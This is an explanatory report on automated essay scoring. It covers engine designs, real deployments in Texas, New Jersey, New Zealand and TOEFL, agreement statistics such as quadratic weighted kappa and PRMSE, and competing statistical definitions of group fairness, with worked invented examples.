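# Fairness, bias and transparency in the automated scoring of student work

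## How computers mark student work, and three ways the marks can go wrong

Automated scoring uses software to mark work that students write or speak. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a short course for testing specialists, defines it as scoring open-ended test questions with algorithms that mimic human scoring. The course says automated scoring has spread because it returns scores sooner and costs less. Testing companies have used it for decades, and its marks can now affect whether a student finishes high school or gets into a university. Researchers and regulators therefore ask whether the software treats groups of students alike, whether it gives the same work the same mark, and whether anyone can explain the result.

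This section is about constructed responses, which are answers that students write or speak, such as essays and short answers, rather than choose from a list. A rubric, which exam boards in England call a mark scheme, sets out in writing what earns each mark. Some rubrics list the points that earn credit. Others describe levels of quality, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it. According to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that the English exams regulator Ofqual (2026) published in January, human markers train on the rubric and align their judgments with a senior examiner's. On longer answers they weigh meaning, structure, accuracy and logic. In most cases no second person checks the mark.

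Even qualified markers disagree. Suppose five of them mark one essay on a scale from 1 to 6 and give it 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4. The average, 3.6, is an estimate of the essay's true score, which is the average mark it would get from all qualified human markers. Nobody can observe a true score directly, because no exam board can get every qualified marker to mark the same essay. A true score is also only as good as the markers' judgement, so any prejudice they all share will affect it.

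### One essay, four kinds of engine

Here is an invented essay by a 14-year-old on whether schools should ban phones:

> Schools should not ban phones. My brother is diabetic and he checks his blood sugar on his. Teachers say phones distract us, but a window distracts us to. If the school takes every phone it takes his as well. Make a rule for lessons and leave the rest alone.

The student's response has 49 words, five sentences, one wrong word ("to" for "too") and a decent argument. A scoring engine is software that assigns marks to constructed responses. For a one-word answer, the engine can apply a fixed rule, such as one mark for "oxygen" and nothing for anything else. Essays need more than a fixed rule, and developers have four main designs for scoring them.

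**A feature-based engine** works from measurements that people choose in advance, such as error rates or average word length. Developers take a few hundred essays that humans have already marked, measure the features in each, and use regression to find the weights that bring the weighted total closest to the human marks. In e-rater, an engine from the American testing company ETS, the calculation has this form:

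mark = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ)

Each z is one feature of the essay, measured in standard deviations above or below the average essay, and each w is that feature's weight. The constants a and b give the machine marks the same average and spread as a human marker's. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) lists ten features for this version of the engine, and the phone essay would do badly on at least two. The organization feature compares an essay with a five-paragraph pattern (an introduction, three paragraphs that each make and support a point, and a conclusion), but the phone essay is a single paragraph. For grammar, the engine adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Before the logarithm, an essay of 49 words with no grammar errors therefore has a rate of 1/49, or about 0.020, while an equally clean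 essay of 400 words has a rate of 0.0025. A teacher who thinks these penalties are unreasonable can find them in the formula and object to them.

**A neural network trained on human marks** has no such list. Software converts the essay's words into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, each with its own adjustable weights, to produce a mark. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's marks with the human marks across all the marked essays, adjusting the weights slightly each time to narrow the gap. Human judgment enters only through the human marks. The finished network may have millions of weights, and no one can tell from them how much the sentence about the diabetic brother added to the total.

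**A fine-tuned language model** starts as a network, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained to predict words from their context in a vast amount of general text. Developers then train it further on marked essays until it sorts new ones into score points. The general text lets the model link "diabetic" with "blood sugar" before developers train it on any marked essays. Feature-based engines, neural networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned models are all called trained engines because developers fit them to responses that people have already marked.

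**A prompted model** skips that step. Someone gives a general-purpose language model the rubric, the phone essay and an instruction to return a mark from 1 to 6, perhaps with a few marked examples. The rubric is text in the input and, as Williamson points out, does not become part of the model. The mark is text in the output. The main advantage is that one system can mark answers to every question. This matters more in England than in most places, because exam boards there write new questions for each session and almost never try them out first, so there are rarely any marked answers to train on. The studies from 2024 and 2025 that Williamson cites still tended to find essay engines trained for one question more accurate than general ones.

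Ofqual's working paper compares the four designs. The main entries, slightly reworded, are these:

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on human marks | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully interpret how the mark arises? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do marks rest on features relevant to the skill? | Designers control this | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
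| Does the same response always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can the builders specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Possible bias from human marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The fine-tuned model does worst on bias in the table, because it can pick up prejudice from both the markers and the general text. It is more repeatable than the table first suggests, since Williamson rates it elsewhere in the paper as more deterministic than a prompted model. The "No" for bias from human marks in a prompted model also seems a little generous, since putting marked examples in the prompt brings some human marking back in. Designers who control the features may still choose them badly. For example, they may include essay length because it improves the match with human marks, even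 where length is construct-irrelevant, meaning that it affects the mark but is not part of the skill the task is meant to measure. The table does not rank the designs by how reliable their marks are, which Williamson calls an empirical question for all four.

### From punched cards to language models

The feature-based approach dates back to December 1964, when Ellis Page's group at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade. Page's 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes the first trial, which used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 at one American high school. At least four teachers judged each essay. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program then measured 30 features, including the number of commas, the number of spelling errors and whether the essay had a title.

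Page openly described these features as stand-ins. A human judge cares about qualities such as aptness of word choice, which Page called "trins", for intrinsic. The computer could only count things that tend to go with those qualities, such as the share of uncommon words, and Page called these "proxes", for approximation. Essay length and variation in word length had the largest weights in the regression. Together, the 30 features had a multiple correlation of .71 with the teachers' judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

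The best-known part of the paper is a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", which shows how closely five judges agreed on 138 essays. Four of the judges were human, and the fifth was a program whose weights came from 138 other essays by other students. The correlations between pairs of judges run from .44 to .61, and the program can't be identified from them. Page took this as a success, and the program did succeed in imitating teachers. But it did so while largely ignoring the order of words and sentences, which every reader depends on.

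Several commercial engines followed in the 1990s, and ETS has used e-rater since 1999. Its first version used more than 60 features. For the second, Attali and Burstein cut the set to ten that a teacher would recognize, such as grammar, organization and vocabulary, and allowed experts to set the weights by hand. They had seen that with purely statistical fitting, a feature could raise the mark on one essay question and lower it on the next. They also noted that a program that counts only length agrees with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, but said that such a program would not be valid.

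Neural networks and language models have since moved the field toward engines that need fewer human decisions about what to measure and are harder to inspect. In the 2023 collection *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, Yaneva and von Davier list the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among the most urgent questions.

### Where engines mark today

The testing company Pearson lists 13 US states that use automated scoring on their state tests. New Jersey shows how the engine's role can grow. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that from around 2016 one human and one engine marked each piece of writing, and a second human read it if the two marks were far apart. By 2025 an engine alone marked about 90 percent of the essays. For the new tests of spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium, assumed that about a quarter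 of responses would go to people, with the system flagging "unusual" or "borderline" work. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reports that New Hampshire, where Cambium's engine had marked most essays, temporarily returned to human markers for its 2024 writing tests. Texas and Massachusetts also use engines, and in both states some of the marks have led to disputes or corrections.

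Language tests have also moved towards automated scoring. Universities use the TOEFL to judge applicants' English, and for years both a human and an engine marked every response, according to TOEFL Resources, a site for people preparing for the test. Under the format that began in January 2026, an engine trained on human ratings scores the writing and speaking sections, as ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2025) explains. Humans step in where the automated scoring "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty", according to the test manual, as quoted by TOEFL Resources.

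In classrooms, the stakes are usually lower and the arrangements less strict. ETS has long sold schools Criterion, a web service that immediately returns an e-rater score and comments on a draft. In England, the awarding body NCFE lets assessors use AI tools for marking, but its *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* holds assessors fully accountable for the marks they give. This is consistent with the position of Ofqual, the national regulator, which does not accept AI as the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024).

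After the government cancelled England's summer 2020 exams, the regulator used an algorithm, a statistical model, to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. This differs from automated scoring because the model did not mark any student work.

How much an engine's mistake matters depends on how the engine is used. If it gives the only mark, the student receives the wrong mark. If it checks a human marker, its mark mainly determines which work gets a second reading. Suppose a teacher gives the phone essay a 4 and the engine gives it a 2. Another person then reads the essay, and the engine's error has taken up some time. The check fails when the human and the engine make the same mistake, because their marks then agree, and an engine trained on human marks is rather likely to repeat human mistakes. Having a human in the process also doesn't guarantee that a human decides the marks. Williamson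 cites the legal argument that if a person approves every machine mark without question, the machine has in effect made the decision.

### Bias, inconsistency and opacity

Marks can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse, and any one of them can occur without the others.

Bias means that a group of students gets marks that are too high or too low for the work they did. A lower average for the group does not prove bias, since the group's work may differ in quality. For example, suppose a science question asks why ice floats and the rubric rewards only the explanation, but the scoring engine takes off a mark for every missing "the" or "a". The company publishes this rule and the engine applies it identically every time, so any student can check the arithmetic. The marks are still biased, because English learners (students whom a school classes as still learning English) will lose marks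 for grammar that the question does not test.

Inconsistency means that the same work gets different marks. An exam board might openly toss a coin for each essay, adding a mark for heads and taking one off for tails. No group would lose marks on average, and everyone would know why the marks changed, but the phone essay could get a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Tuesday. People seem to mind this less than bias. Williamson quotes a researcher, Newton, who remarks with slight irony that random error is "almost fair by definition", because it involves no prejudice. But it can still put a student just below the pass mark.

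Opacity means that nobody can say why a work got its mark, or that the student has no way to contest it. A neural network whose marks equal the true scores for every group and never vary can still be opaque. If a student asks why she got a 2, the developers can show her millions of weights but no reason. Even though the mark is right, she cannot know that and has no basis for contesting it. A simple weighted sum is just as opaque if the company will not reveal what goes into it. When Attali and Burstein surveyed e-rater's competitors in 2006, they found one that used hundreds of undisclosed features.

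Human markers are partly opaque too. Yaneva and von Davier ask whether human marks are interpretable at all, and decades of research have not fully explained how markers arrive at them. But a marker can understand the sentence about the diabetic brother, go back to the rubric, and defend the mark or change it. A prompted model will also produce a justification on request, but Williamson warns that the steps in that justification need not be the ones that led to the model's answer.

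## Agreement with human markers, and why it does not show fairness

Testing companies usually defend a scoring engine by showing how closely its marks match human ones, as Page did in 1967 with the table of five judges. These figures are easy to produce because a testing program that employs markers already has their marks. They measure the size of the engine's errors across all students, but bias depends on which students the errors affect and whether they raise or lower those students' marks.

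### What each statistic rewards and hides

Exact agreement is the percentage of responses to which the engine and a human give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. Agreement within one point also counts marks that differ by one point. It shows whether the engine makes large errors, but it hides every one-point error, even if all of them affect the same students.

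Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the engine's marks rise and fall with the human's. An engine can score well by putting essays in the same order as the human, even if its marks are consistently too high or too low. An engine that marked every essay two points lower than the human did would have a correlation of 1.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the most widely used of these measures, allows for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck. On a scale with k possible marks, the formula is:

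κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the engine. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the engine's marks were shuffled at random among the essays. The weight w makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. Since (k − 1)² appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels, and kappa is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two marks to the average squared gap after shuffling. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when the engine is harsher throughout, but often not by much. According to the testing company ACT (2023), the two statistics are often within .01 of each other.

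All of these measures compare the engine with a human whose own mark may be off. Take an essay with a true score of 3.6. If the marker gives it a 3 and the engine gives it a 4, the engine is closer to the true score but still loses credit. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, deals with this by using the true score as the standard:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine mark and true score) / (variance of the true scores)

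A value of 1 means the engine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average mark. The value can be estimated without observing true scores if two people mark a sample of the essays, because their disagreements show how much human error to subtract.

PRMSE can differ sharply from kappa. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention a test question with a kappa of .86 and a PRMSE of only .25. But neither measure is very sensitive to a shift in the average mark. In a simulation, Casabianca and colleagues shifted the engine's marks by about 0.37 of a standard deviation on a question it had scored extremely well. PRMSE fell from .986 to .847 and kappa from .896 to .844, so both still looked good. PRMSE falls with the square of the shift,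 so a shift of 0.1 would have lowered it by only .01.

### The limits that testing programs set

PARCC, a group of US states that developed shared school tests, studied automated scoring in 2014 and found that engines performed as well as human markers. The public could not easily obtain the study at first, according to THE Journal's *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (2016). According to *PARCC Research Results* (Lochbaum, 2016), a set of slides from Pearson, the company flagged the engine's results for a student group if exact agreement was below 65 percent, correlation or quadratic weighted kappa was below .70, or plain kappa was below .40. Both kappas correct for chance agreement, but plain kappa gives no credit for near misses.

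Pearson also set limits relative to the agreement between two human markers. It flagged an engine whose exact agreement with a human was more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans, and a gap of more than .10 on the other three measures. These limits are sensible, since no engine can match markers reliably when they do not match each other, but they also allow an engine to pass with lower agreement where human marking is poor.

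Several of these numbers come from a framework that testing researchers published in 2012. Casabianca and colleagues explain that .70 became the usual minimum because its square is about one half, which means the engine accounts for roughly half of the variation in human marks. This minimum is a convention, and it gives little indication of how much harm the unexplained half might do.

Texas applies similar limits to STAAR, its state tests. In the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the engine matched the final human mark on 87.1 percent of short answers in a random sample, while two human readers matched each other on 84.8 percent. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the readers' disagreements in the final marks.

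ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) suggests a minimum PRMSE of .70, and about .95 where the engine directly replaces a human. It allows lower values for low-stakes tests and recommends higher ones where a single essay decides much of the result. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers now apply the same agreement statistics to prompted models, and it lists fairness checks separately.

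### A biased engine with excellent agreement

In this invented example, a human and an engine mark the same 1,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. In both groups, the human gives a 2 to 20 percent of the essays, a 3 to 30 percent, a 4 to 30 percent and a 5 to 20 percent. For now, each human mark counts as the true score. The engine matches the human on every A essay, but at each human mark it scores half of the B essays one point too low.

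The engine's mark is one point off on 50 of the 1,000 essays, so the average squared gap is 0.05. After shuffling, the average squared gap would be 2.15, which is the sum of the variance of the human marks (1.05), the variance of the engine's marks (1.0975) and the square of the difference between their averages (0.0025). Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.05/2.15, or about .98.

| | PARCC's floor | All 1,000 essays | Group A | Group B |
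|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement within one point | none listed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain kappa | .40 | .93 | 1 | .35 |
| Correlation | .70 | .98 | 1 | .90 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | .70 | .98 | 1 | .81 |
| Average machine mark minus average human mark | | −0.05 | 0 | −0.5 |

The overall figures are better than most real engines achieve, yet students in group B lose half a point on average. PRMSE does not reveal this loss either. It is 1 − 0.05/1.05, or .952, which is just above the .95 at which ETS expects little opportunity for bias across groups, but that expectation is too optimistic when a group is small.

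Calculating the statistics separately for each group, as Pearson did for PARCC, would reveal a problem in group B, where exact agreement and plain kappa fall below the floor. Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa still pass, so a program that relied only on those two would miss it.

Even the failing figures do not show that group B is losing marks. Suppose the engine had instead marked 25 of the B essays a point too high and 25 a point too low. Group B would lose nothing on average, but its exact agreement would still be 50 percent and its quadratic weighted kappa would still be about .81. Its correlation would be worse, at .82 instead of .90, because errors in both directions lower correlation more than errors in one direction. Exact agreement only counts mismatches and kappa squares each gap, so neither shows whether the marks were too high or too low. The last row of the table keeps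 the sign of the gap, and dividing it by a standard deviation gives the standardized mean difference.

The example also assumed that the human marks were right. If markers took half a point off group B's essays out of prejudice, an engine that copied their marks exactly would have ideal results for both groups in every row of the table. ETS therefore wants evidence that the human marks as a whole are unbiased before anyone treats agreement with them as evidence for the engine.

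### What "within one point" is worth

In November 2026 CoGrader, which makes AI grading software for teachers, announced that its Texas grader had come within one point of the official mark on 98.3 percent of 1,764 responses. The figure is the company's own, from a press release that EdTech Chronicle published as *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026).

Despite the headline, the 98.3 percent covers short answers as well as essays. The release gives 99.7 percent for short answers and 96.0 percent for essays, which implies that about three-fifths of the responses were short answers. CoGrader's short-answer tool, *AI STAAR SCR Grader*, marks from 0 to 2. On that scale, software that gave every student a 1 would always be within one point of the human mark. Two markers who each picked 0, 1 or 2 at random would be within one point of each other 78 percent of the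 time. Some Texas writing questions are worth only one point, according to the state's English I scoring guide (Texas Education Agency, 2026), so two marks on those questions can never differ by more than one point.

The essay figure is more informative, because Texas marks essays out of five and two markers giving marks at random would be within one point of each other only 44 percent of the time. But it also means that about one essay in 25 was at least two points out. An engine could take one point from every essay by an English learner, which is a fifth of the available marks, without lowering the figure.

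CoGrader's exact agreement, 80.4 percent, is more informative. The company compares it with 63 to 75 percent between two trained Texas markers. But the responses came from the state's scoring guides and training materials, which include examples chosen to illustrate each mark, so they may be easier to mark than ordinary work. The grader also uses the published scoring guides for calibration, and any response used for both calibration and testing would have made the test easier still. The press release gives no results by student group.

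### How the scale and the spread of marks change the figures

A longer scale makes exact agreement harder to reach, but it often raises kappa. New Zealand uses an engine to mark a national writing assessment on four elements, each from 0 to 4. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared its marks with human ones in two ways, using the same engine, markers and student work. On the separate elements, exact agreement was 79.6 percent, agreement within one point was 99.8 percent and kappa was .763. When they added the four elements into a total out of 16, exact agreement fell to 40.1 percent and agreement within one point fell to 84.5 percent, while kappa rose to .872.

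Comparing exact agreement across different scales can be misleading, as results from Texas show. In tenth grade, the engine had a kappa of .87 on both a one-point writing question and the essay's ideas mark, which runs from 0 to 6. Exact agreement was 93.6 percent on the writing question and 49.8 percent on the ideas mark.

Kappa also depends on how widely the marks are spread, because the spread determines the gap after shuffling. If half the essays in each group deserved a 3 and half a 4, the invented engine's kappa would drop from .98 to .91. If 96 percent deserved a 4 and the rest a 3, it would drop to .61 and fail the usual test. The engine makes 50 errors of the same size in all three cases. A testing program can also raise kappa by including blank responses, which every marker gives the lowest mark. Texas removes such responses before calculating its figures.

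New Zealand's results contain a likely example of this effect. Between a 2025 assessment and the next in 2026, exact agreement on the elements rose from 72.7 to 79.6 percent, but kappa barely changed, from .762 to .763. The marks in the second sample were probably closer together, since kappa stayed almost the same while errors fell. The exam authority had picked the two samples in different ways, both times favoring work that was hard to mark.

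The same effect complicates comparisons between groups. If most English learners in a sample get low marks, their marks will vary little, and kappa may be lower for them than for other students even if the engine's errors are no larger.

### Why agreement still comes first

Agreement statistics do limit bias, because an engine whose errors are small on average cannot be scoring any large group far too low. With a PRMSE of .95, the engine's average error for a group that makes up half the students can be at most 0.32 of a standard deviation of the true scores. With a PRMSE of .70, it can be as much as 0.77. For a group with a tenth of the students, the limits are 0.71 and 1.73. Each limit is the square root of (1 − PRMSE) / p, where p is the group's share of students. Serious bias against a small group is therefore possible even when agreement is good, and poor agreement allows it against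 a group of any size.

Weak agreement can also point to a faulty question. ETS built a separate engine for each of five writing questions on one test. The first question had the worst results of the five, with a kappa of .50 and a PRMSE of .28. The engine's average mark for one racial or ethnic group also differed from the human average by .145 of a standard deviation, just inside the common limit of .15. Reviewers found the question's wording potentially troublesome, and the group was large enough for the effect on its scores to matter. ETS left the question out of the reported scores.

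## How equal treatment of groups is defined and tested

The standardized mean difference shows whether an engine scores a group's work higher or lower than humans do. How large that gap should be when an engine treats everyone alike depends on the definition of equal treatment, and researchers have proposed several that can contradict one another.

### Three definitions

Below, M is the machine mark, T is the true score and G is the student's group. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among students with the same".

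- Independence, M ⊥ G: every group gets the same distribution of machine marks.
- Separation, M ⊥ G | T: students with the same true score get the same distribution of machine marks whatever their group.
- Sufficiency, T ⊥ G | M: students with the same machine mark have the same distribution of true scores whatever their group.

If students at two schools write essays that all have a true score of 4, separation allows the engine to give some of them a 3 and some a 5, but only in the same proportions at both schools. Sufficiency requires that, among all the essays the engine marked 4, the true scores are spread in the same way at both schools. Separation matters most to students, because it concerns the marks their work will get, while sufficiency matters most to a university that sees only the mark and has to decide what it is worth.

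Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, consider independence too strict for tests. If one group really writes better, the engine can equalize the marks only by underrating that group or overrating the others. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, do not expect equal marks either, since students have unequal social and educational resources. A useless engine that gives everybody a 3 would also satisfy independence. Independence is more appropriate in hiring, where American guidelines from 1978 treat a selection procedure as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

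Separation is close to a check that testing companies have run for decades. A test question shows differential item functioning if students of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. In the common Mantel–Haenszel version, analysts sort students by total score and compare the groups within each score band. Among students with 20 out of 30, for example, boys and girls should have the same odds of getting the question right, even if more girls than boys reach 20. Separation applies the same test with the machine mark in place of the right answer and the true score of the response in place of ability. *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* extends this idea to algorithms in general, under the name differential algorithmic functioning.

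Differential item functioning compares students of equal overall ability, while separation compares single responses of equal quality. Johnson and McCaffrey point out that a scoring engine could fail separation on one question and still measure overall writing ability fairly. If it passes on every question, the total score is also fair.

### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

An engine that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the groups differ in true score. Suppose an engine only passes or fails essays. In both groups, it passes 90 percent of the essays that deserve to pass and fails 90 percent of those that deserve to fail, so it satisfies separation.

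| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve to pass | 600 | 200 |
| Of these, essays the engine passes | 540 | 180 |
| Essays that deserve to fail | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, essays the engine passes | 40 | 80 |
| Share of the engine's passes that are deserved | 93% | 69% |
| Share of the engine's fails that are deserved | 86% | 97% |

A pass is weaker evidence of a good essay in group B, so sufficiency fails. The engine makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but a larger share of group B's essays are weak, so more of its passes are mistakes. The developers could raise the 69 percent by making it harder for group B alone to pass. Good essays from group B would then fail more often than equally good essays from group A, which violates separation.

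Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the general result for outcomes with two values, such as deserving to pass or not. Let f(m) be the share of essays with machine mark m that deserve to pass. Sufficiency makes f the same in both groups, and its average within a group is simply the share of that group's essays that deserve to pass, p. Separation means that the average of f among deserving essays, u, is the same in both groups, and so is its average among undeserving essays, v. Therefore:

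p_A = p_A·u + (1 − p_A)·v

p_B = p_B·u + (1 − p_B)·v

Subtracting one line from the other gives p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(u − v). If p_A and p_B differ, u − v must equal 1. Since u and v both lie between 0 and 1, u must be 1 and v must be 0. Whether an essay deserves to pass can then always be determined from its machine mark, which is true only of a perfect engine.

Longer scales allow some rather artificial exceptions. An engine might make mistakes among essays worth 1 to 3 and among essays worth 4 to 6, but never confuse the two ranges. It could then satisfy both conditions if the groups differed only in how many essays fell into each range. If the engine can give any mark to an essay of any true score, Bayes' rule implies that the two conditions conflict again.

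Researchers on educational and employment tests found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, the argument intensified in 2016 over COMPAS, software that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica objected that the software violated separation: among defendants who did not reoffend, it labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer defended the software on the basis of sufficiency, replying that the same score meant the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and both sides' figures could be correct.

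Although the two conditions conflict, an engine can partly satisfy both. Benger and Ligett relax both conditions and show that, when the data reveal a person's group, the trade-off between them follows a convex curve. An engine that satisfies one condition exactly can therefore move closer to the other by giving up fairly little of the first, but each further step requires giving up more. The conflict is smaller for more accurate engines.

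Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because whenever two groups' data differ, some criterion not on the list will fail. I don't think this is a reason to give up on testing marking engines.

Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data is a possible violation, including a difference in how well the groups write. But the theorem also means that a company that reports three passed checks has shown only that its engine passed those three.

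### The standardized mean difference and its limit

In symbols, the standardized mean difference for group g is:

SMD_g = (M̄_g − H̄_g) / s_g

Here M̄_g is the group's average machine mark, H̄_g is its average human mark and s_g is a standard deviation. The usual limit comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 paper *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which is also the source of the .70 minimum for kappa. It recommends a value between −0.10 and +0.10 for every group. For s_g, it uses the square root of the average of the variances of the human and machine marks. Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that the standard deviation of the human marks may suit engines that replace human markers.

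*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) lists the framework's three other group checks. They test whether machine and human marks are equally closely related in each group, whether the machine marks are equally reliable, and whether they predict a second human mark or some outside measure equally well. None of the three has a numerical limit. Johnson and McCaffrey consider the standardized mean difference the only direct test for bias of the four, and in their experience it is also the most common. A competition to score answers from NAEP, the US national school assessment, required it as the only fairness check. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) lists it alongside exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa.

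The 0.10 limit is stricter than the 0.15 that Casabianca and colleagues mention, and the ETS writing question that narrowly passed at 0.15 would have failed under it.

To see what 0.10 means for students, suppose a group's marks follow a bell curve and the pass mark is the group's average, so that 50 in 100 pass. If the engine lowers every mark by 0.10 of a standard deviation, 46 in 100 pass. If the pass mark is instead one standard deviation above the average, the same shift reduces the number who pass from about 16 in 100 to just under 14. This affects fewer students, but they are about one in seven of those who would have passed.

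These figures apply when the result depends on a single response. On a longer test, a gap on one question matters less, but gaps in the same direction on every question add up. With six equally weighted questions whose marks correlate at .5, a gap of 0.10 on each becomes a gap of 0.13 on the total.

Small groups can also exceed the limit by chance. If machine and human marks correlate at .75 and there is no real gap, this will happen to a group of 100 students about one time in six. Checking ten small groups on every question is therefore likely to produce some false alarms.

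### How an engine can satisfy separation and still fail

The standardized mean difference has a more basic flaw, which Johnson and McCaffrey derive algebraically. Put true scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and divide the students into two equally large groups with average true scores of +0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the squared correlation between the engine's marks and the true scores is 0.8, and that the developers fitted the engine to make its average squared error as small as possible. Its marks then follow this equation:

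M = 0.8T + e

The error e averages zero and is unrelated to the student's group. The true score is multiplied by 0.8 because an engine that cannot predict scores exactly is most accurate when it keeps its scores near the average. A response with a true score of 1 gets 0.8 on average, and a response with a true score of −1 gets −0.8. This bunching of scores toward the middle of the scale is called score compression, and it means that strong work scores too low and weak work too high.

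The equation is the same for both groups, so the engine satisfies separation. But human marks average out to the true score, and the group averages therefore differ:

Stronger group: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.10

Weaker group: 0.8 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) = +0.10

If 80 percent of the variance in human marks reflects true scores, each group's human marks have a standard deviation of exactly 1, and the standardized mean differences are also −0.10 and +0.10. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation instead makes each difference 0.11 in size, and the engine fails the test.

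The check correctly shows that the stronger group loses a tenth of a standard deviation on average, but the loss comes from compression, which lowers the marks of equally strong students by the same amount in either group. A developer who mistook this for group bias could add 0.10 to every mark in the stronger group and subtract 0.10 from every mark in the weaker one. Both gaps would disappear, but two students with the same true score would then get marks 0.20 apart because of their group.

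This happens because the check is closer to sufficiency. The gaps are zero when, in every group, an engine's mark equals the average true score of the responses that receive it. The engine in the example doesn't meet that condition, because among students with the same machine mark, those in the stronger group have true scores 0.25 higher on average.

Rescaling can hide the problem. Many programs stretch the machine marks until their average and spread match those of the human marks. Under separation, the gap in human standard deviations is then:

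(r_MT − r_HT) × the group's average true score

Here r_MT is the correlation of the machine marks with the true scores, and r_HT is the same correlation for a single human's marks. In the example the two are equal, so stretching removes the gaps. When the 2012 framework came out, ETS used linear engines and often rescaled their marks, which helps explain the choice of check. But if the engine follows true scores better than a single human does, stretching opens a gap in the other direction, and the stronger group's marks appear too high.

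Loukina and colleagues found the same effect with real human marks. They took 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, with equal numbers of speakers of six native languages, and simulated an engine by adding random noise to the human marks. The simulation used no information about native language. Its marks correlated at .83 with the human ones. Even so, German speakers, whose human marks averaged 3.35 out of 4, had a standardized mean difference of −0.13, and Japanese speakers, whose human marks averaged 2.29, had one of +0.11. When the researchers drew a sample in which all six groups had the same distribution of human marks, every gap fell below 0.02.

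They conclude that the developers of such an engine should make it more accurate at the ends of the scale, and that looking for something peculiar in how it handles German speakers would be a waste of time.

### Comparing students with the same human mark

Loukina and colleagues propose three measures that separate effects that the standardized mean difference combines. Each uses a regression to calculate R², the share of variation that the student's group explains.

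*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes three measures of group differences as standard in the field. Overall score accuracy uses a regression to predict the squared difference between the machine and human scores, (M − H)², from the student's group. A high R² means that the engine is less accurate for some groups, whether its scores are too high or too low. Overall score difference uses group to predict M − H, which also shows the direction of the error. Conditional score difference compares students who got the same human score. Analysts first predict M − H from the human score alone, then add group and record how much R² rises. This measure is the closest of the three to separation, but it uses the human score in place of the true score.

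The researchers tried them on simulated engines and on a real one that measured 77 features of speech. "None" in this table means no statistically significant effect:

| Engine | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: random marks | .020 | .189 | none |
| Simulated: human mark plus noise | .003 | .058 | none |
| Simulated: countries only | .011 | .002 | .207 |
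| Real: all 77 features | .002 | .017 | .062 |
| Real: a separate model for each language | .003 | none | .135 |
| Real: 34 selected features | .004 | .045 | .030 |

The "countries only" engine based its marks on each speaker's native country and the country where they took the test, and used nothing they said. Its overall score difference was nearly perfect because it gave each group roughly that group's usual average. But it would have given too low a mark to a fluent speaker from a country with low averages, and its conditional score difference of .207 reflects this. The random engine passed the conditional check because it scored every group equally badly. A fairness check is therefore of little use unless the engine also agrees reasonably well with human markers.

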